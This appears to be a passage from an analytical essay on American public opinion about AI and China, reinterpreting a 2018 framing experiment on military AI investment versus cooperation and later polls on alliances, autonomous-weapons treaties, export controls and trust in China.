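Everyone then rated two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race." The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China against the dangers of an arms race, even at the cost of "some of the U.S.'s advantages." Its examples of cooperation were joint work between American and Chinese AI labs and common safety standards.

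| Text shown | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Invest: mean score | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree | Cooperate: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 14% | 0.62 | 49% | 16% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 0.54 | 46% | 19% | 0.44 |
| War risks | 46% | 20% | 0.43 | 50% | 16% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 0.61 | 51% | 15% | 0.60 |

The mean scores run from −2 to +2 and leave out people who did not know.

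The two policies were equally popular in the control group. Each statement mentioned a drawback, which makes agreement stronger evidence of support. But the agree/disagree format tends to raise agreement, and even the control group had just read about an arms race.

### What a fall of 27% means

In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, 46% of the group given the war-risks text agreed with military investment, compared with 49% of the control group. With groups of about 500, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to six points. The paper reports that the text reduced agreement "by 27%," which sounds as if more than a quarter of supporters changed their minds.

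The 27% refers to the mean score. The center scored "strongly agree" as 2, "somewhat agree" as 1, the neutral answer as 0, "somewhat disagree" as −1 and "strongly disagree" as −2. Unlike the share who agree, the mean score changes when people move between strong and weak agreement or from neutral to opposed. In the war-risks group, fewer people agreed strongly (18%, against 23% in the control group) and more disagreed, so the mean differed more clearly than the share who agreed.

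Without the "don't know" answers, the control group's mean is (2 × 23.4 + 26.0 − 8.9 − 2 × 4.9) / 86.7, or 0.62. The same calculation gives 0.43 for the war-risks group, which is 31% lower. Assigning the "don't know" answers the whole sample's average score instead gives a difference of 27%, so the center probably used a similar method.

A percentage change in a score like this depends on where zero falls on the scale. If the center had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the means would have been 3.62 and 3.43, a fall of only 5%. The difference of 0.19 points is small on a scale that is four points long. The wording in the report's executive summary, that the text "slightly decreases" support, is more accurate.

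Even that small effect is uncertain. Three texts and two statements make six comparisons with the control group, so if none of the texts had an effect, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison would be significant at the 5% level. The common humanity text contained the same warning about the dangers of an arms race, yet support for investment in that group was almost the same as in the control group. Musk's mention of a world war may explain the difference, Hawking's hopeful ending may have offset the warning, or the difference may be due to chance.

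None of the texts clearly changed support for cooperation with China, which stayed between 46% and 51%.

### Whether people wanted both

The two answers were almost uncorrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so people who favored cooperation were about as likely as anyone else to favor military investment. If the answers were independent, about 24% of the control group (49% of 49%) would have agreed with both statements.

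Some people may have seen more conflict between the two policies than the correlation suggests. People who tend to agree with any statement would agree with both, partly hiding a negative relationship among the rest.

The center also reports that 29% of those who favored cooperation favored military investment, which is hard to reconcile with the near-zero correlation between the two answers. About 48% of the whole sample favored investment, so the figure for supporters of cooperation should be close to 48% too. If it was really 29%, about 66% of everyone else must have favored investment, and the correlation would be clearly negative. The 29% may count only one of the two "agree" answers, but we can't check this because the center's tables don't show how many people gave each combination of answers.

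The correlation was somewhat stronger in the war-risks group, at −0.12, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Additional data analysis results*. The center concluded that this group was more likely to see the policies as mutually exclusive. But with a correlation that weak, one answer accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in the other, so even in this group most people did not treat the policies as alternatives.

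### What the two countries could agree on

The center also asked how likely it was that the United States and China "can cooperate" on each of five AI problems. Each respondent rated three of them, using the same seven ranges as its question about the likely effects of an arms race.

The mean was highest, at 48%, for making sure AI systems are safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, and lowest, at 40%, for preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties. Counting each range as its midpoint gives means of about 45% for preventing AI cyberattacks, 43% for banning lethal autonomous weapons, and 40% for guaranteeing a good standard of living to people who lose their jobs to automation.

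The center took these results as a sign that Americans saw some potential for cooperation, but they could also be read as doubt. Even for safe and trustworthy AI, 32% put the chance of cooperation below 40%, while 28% put it above 60%. The most common answer for every problem was 40–60%, which is also a natural choice for someone who doesn't know. Respondents were also predicting what the countries could do, not saying what they should do. Someone could strongly want a ban on autonomous weapons and still think China would never accept one.

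### Cooperation with allies and other countries

Later surveys found support for cooperation with other partners. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 61% of people wanted the United States to develop AI with allies, in either a broad coalition or a smaller group, while 14% wanted it to work alone. Vigers and Lall report that 58% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans chose the broad coalition, but only 19% of Republicans wanted the country to work alone. The parties therefore disagreed more about the size of the group than about whether to have partners.

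Most respondents probably did not picture China in either group. In May 2026, only 22% of Americans told YouGov that China was friendly or an ally. Gallup's question was also about developing AI, so it doesn't show whether people wanted shared limits on it.

In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, 55% supported working with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI, 26% opposed it and 19% were not sure. Support was 55% among Democrats, 49% among Republicans and 60% among independents. These differences are small for subgroups of a few hundred people. The question compared the standards to international agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety, which may have made the standards sound familiar and practical.

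The proposal was less popular than a formal safety review at home, which 65% of the same respondents supported and 19% opposed. One possible reason is that the argument against the proposal was based on China staying outside the agreement. Some people who opposed it for that reason might support an agreement that also bound China.

### Who should run advanced AI

RAND's 2025 survey asked whom people would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above."

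"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose another option, more than half picked a public-private or multinational partnership. The paper treats this as a sign of openness to international and collaborative oversight, but a public-private partnership can be entirely American, and a multinational one could include China or consist only of allies.

The paper interprets "none of the above" as having no opinion. It could also mean distrust of every institution listed, since respondents had no separate "not sure" answer.

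When respondents to the same survey rated how concerned they would be if China led the world in AI, 72% gave at least a 6 out of 10, and 38% gave a 10. The paper uses a regression to relate this concern to respondents' choice of institution, controlling for age, sex, income and views about monitoring and American leadership. The regression compares each choice with "none of the above."

People who worried more about China were more likely to choose the US government or private firms over "none of the above". Each additional point of concern was associated with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government (e^0.135 ≈ 1.14) and about 11% higher odds of choosing private firms. The estimate for a multinational partnership was slightly negative (−0.046), but too small to distinguish from zero.

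Sargent and colleagues suggest that tensions with China may need attention before Americans will accept governance by institutions outside the United States, but their regression only weakly supports this. The importance people placed on monitoring advanced AI was a better predictor of whether they chose a multinational partnership. Each additional point of importance was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing one. These are associations from one survey, so they don't show that raising concern about monitoring would increase support for international bodies.

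### A treaty on autonomous weapons

In a University of Maryland survey, 74% of respondents wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it (Program for Public Consultation, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Support was nearly identical among Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%).

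The 1,202 adults, from several opt-in panels, read a briefing and arguments on both sides before answering, so their answers may differ from what people would say without preparation. Between 74% and 81% found the arguments for the treaty convincing, while 60% to 64% found the arguments against it convincing, including that limits on the United States and its allies could give enemies the upper hand.

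Support was down seven points from 81% in the program's March 2024 survey. Each survey had a margin of error of about three points, so the decline is probably real, though modest.

The treaty result is compatible with Gallup's finding, also from 2025, that 53% would support American autonomous weapons if other nations developed them first. A person can want every country to give up a weapon and still not want the United States to be the only one without it, which is the situation an enforceable treaty is meant to prevent. However, as the program describes the proposal, it did not specify which countries would have to join, so the 74% doesn't measure how many would accept a treaty without China.

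### Export controls and trust in China

Support for cooperation does not extend to sharing technology freely. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 64% supported and 16% opposed controls on exports of AI software and hardware to "China, Russia, and other adversary nations." Support was 72% among Republicans and 61% among Democrats. Respondents read that the controls could protect national security but could also hurt American companies and push other countries to build their own AI industries. Calling China an adversary in the question may have raised support.

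The same poll found majorities for export controls and for shared standards. The two policies are compatible, because the United States could refuse to sell advanced chips to China and still agree with it on tests or limits for the most powerful systems.

Suspicion of Chinese companies is one reason for caution about sharing technology. In the American Compass survey of May 2026, 70% agreed that the Chinese Communist Party controls both the country's private companies and its military, so helping one can also help the other. The remaining 30% thought Americans could do business with the companies while avoiding the military. Majorities in both parties and every generation held the first view.

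Americans also doubt that China would keep an agreement on AI. In a May 2024 poll for America's New Majority Project, McLaughlin & Associates asked how much they trusted the Chinese Communist Party "to comply with potential international agreements" limiting AI development. About three-quarters (74%) had no trust that it would, while 14% trusted it somewhat, 4% trusted it a great deal and 9% did not know. The share with no trust was 82% among Republicans and 66% among Democrats.

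Several features of the poll probably increased the distrust respondents reported. They had just answered a question about China and its Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI. The answer choices included nothing between "somewhat" and "no trust," such as "not much." The question named the party instead of the country or its government.

Such names can affect people's answers. In an experiment described in *Americans favor cooperation with China, despite Washington’s tougher approach* (Collitt, Jao and Tsai, 2026), people read a fictitious article that blamed intellectual property theft on either the "Chinese government" or "China." Of those who read the "Chinese government" version, 28% had a very favorable view of Chinese immigrants, compared with 14% of those who read the "China" version. The experiment measured opinion of immigrants, so it doesn't show how much a different name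 would have changed the trust result.

In the McLaughlin poll, 89% of baby boomers and older voters had no trust that China would comply, compared with 30% of Generation Z, the youngest voters. Among Generation Z, 49% had at least some trust. The sample included only about 300 people under 30, so the exact figures are uncertain, but chance can't explain a 59-point gap.

A voter who expects China to cheat could reject any agreement or could accept one only with inspections and penalties. McLaughlin did not ask respondents which they preferred.

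### Closer relations, but not shared AI research

General polls about China, which did not concern AI, suggest that many Americans want better relations. In a June 2025 poll sponsored by the Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans, 59% wanted Washington to cooperate more closely with the Chinese government on diplomacy and on policies affecting both countries (Collitt and colleagues). More than half also supported cooperation and engagement in a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey (Kafura, 2026, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*).

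Americans can want to engage with a country they do not see as a friend. According to YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026), 28% considered China an enemy in November 2026 and another 32% considered it unfriendly.

More Americans want a closer relationship with China than want to share AI research with it. YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a poll from May 2026, found that 35% wanted a closer relationship and 15% a more distant one. Only 10% said American companies should share AI research with Chinese companies, while 53% said they should not and 36% were not sure. Sharing medical research was more popular, with 39% in favor and 31% opposed, so general suspicion of Chinese companies doesn't fully explain the opposition to sharing AI research.

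This is the closest recent question to the 2018 statement about cooperating with China, which gave joint work between AI labs as an example. But the 2018 statement also mentioned common safety standards and cited the dangers of an arms race as a reason to cooperate, so the difference between 49% and 10% is not evidence that support for cooperation has collapsed.

No published poll seems to have repeated the 2018 statement. None of the later polls described above asked Americans directly whether the two governments should make an agreement on AI, and none measured opinion of the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026. A pollster asking about that dialogue would have to decide what to call its subject, because the White House said the two leaders had settled on "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," according to CBS News.
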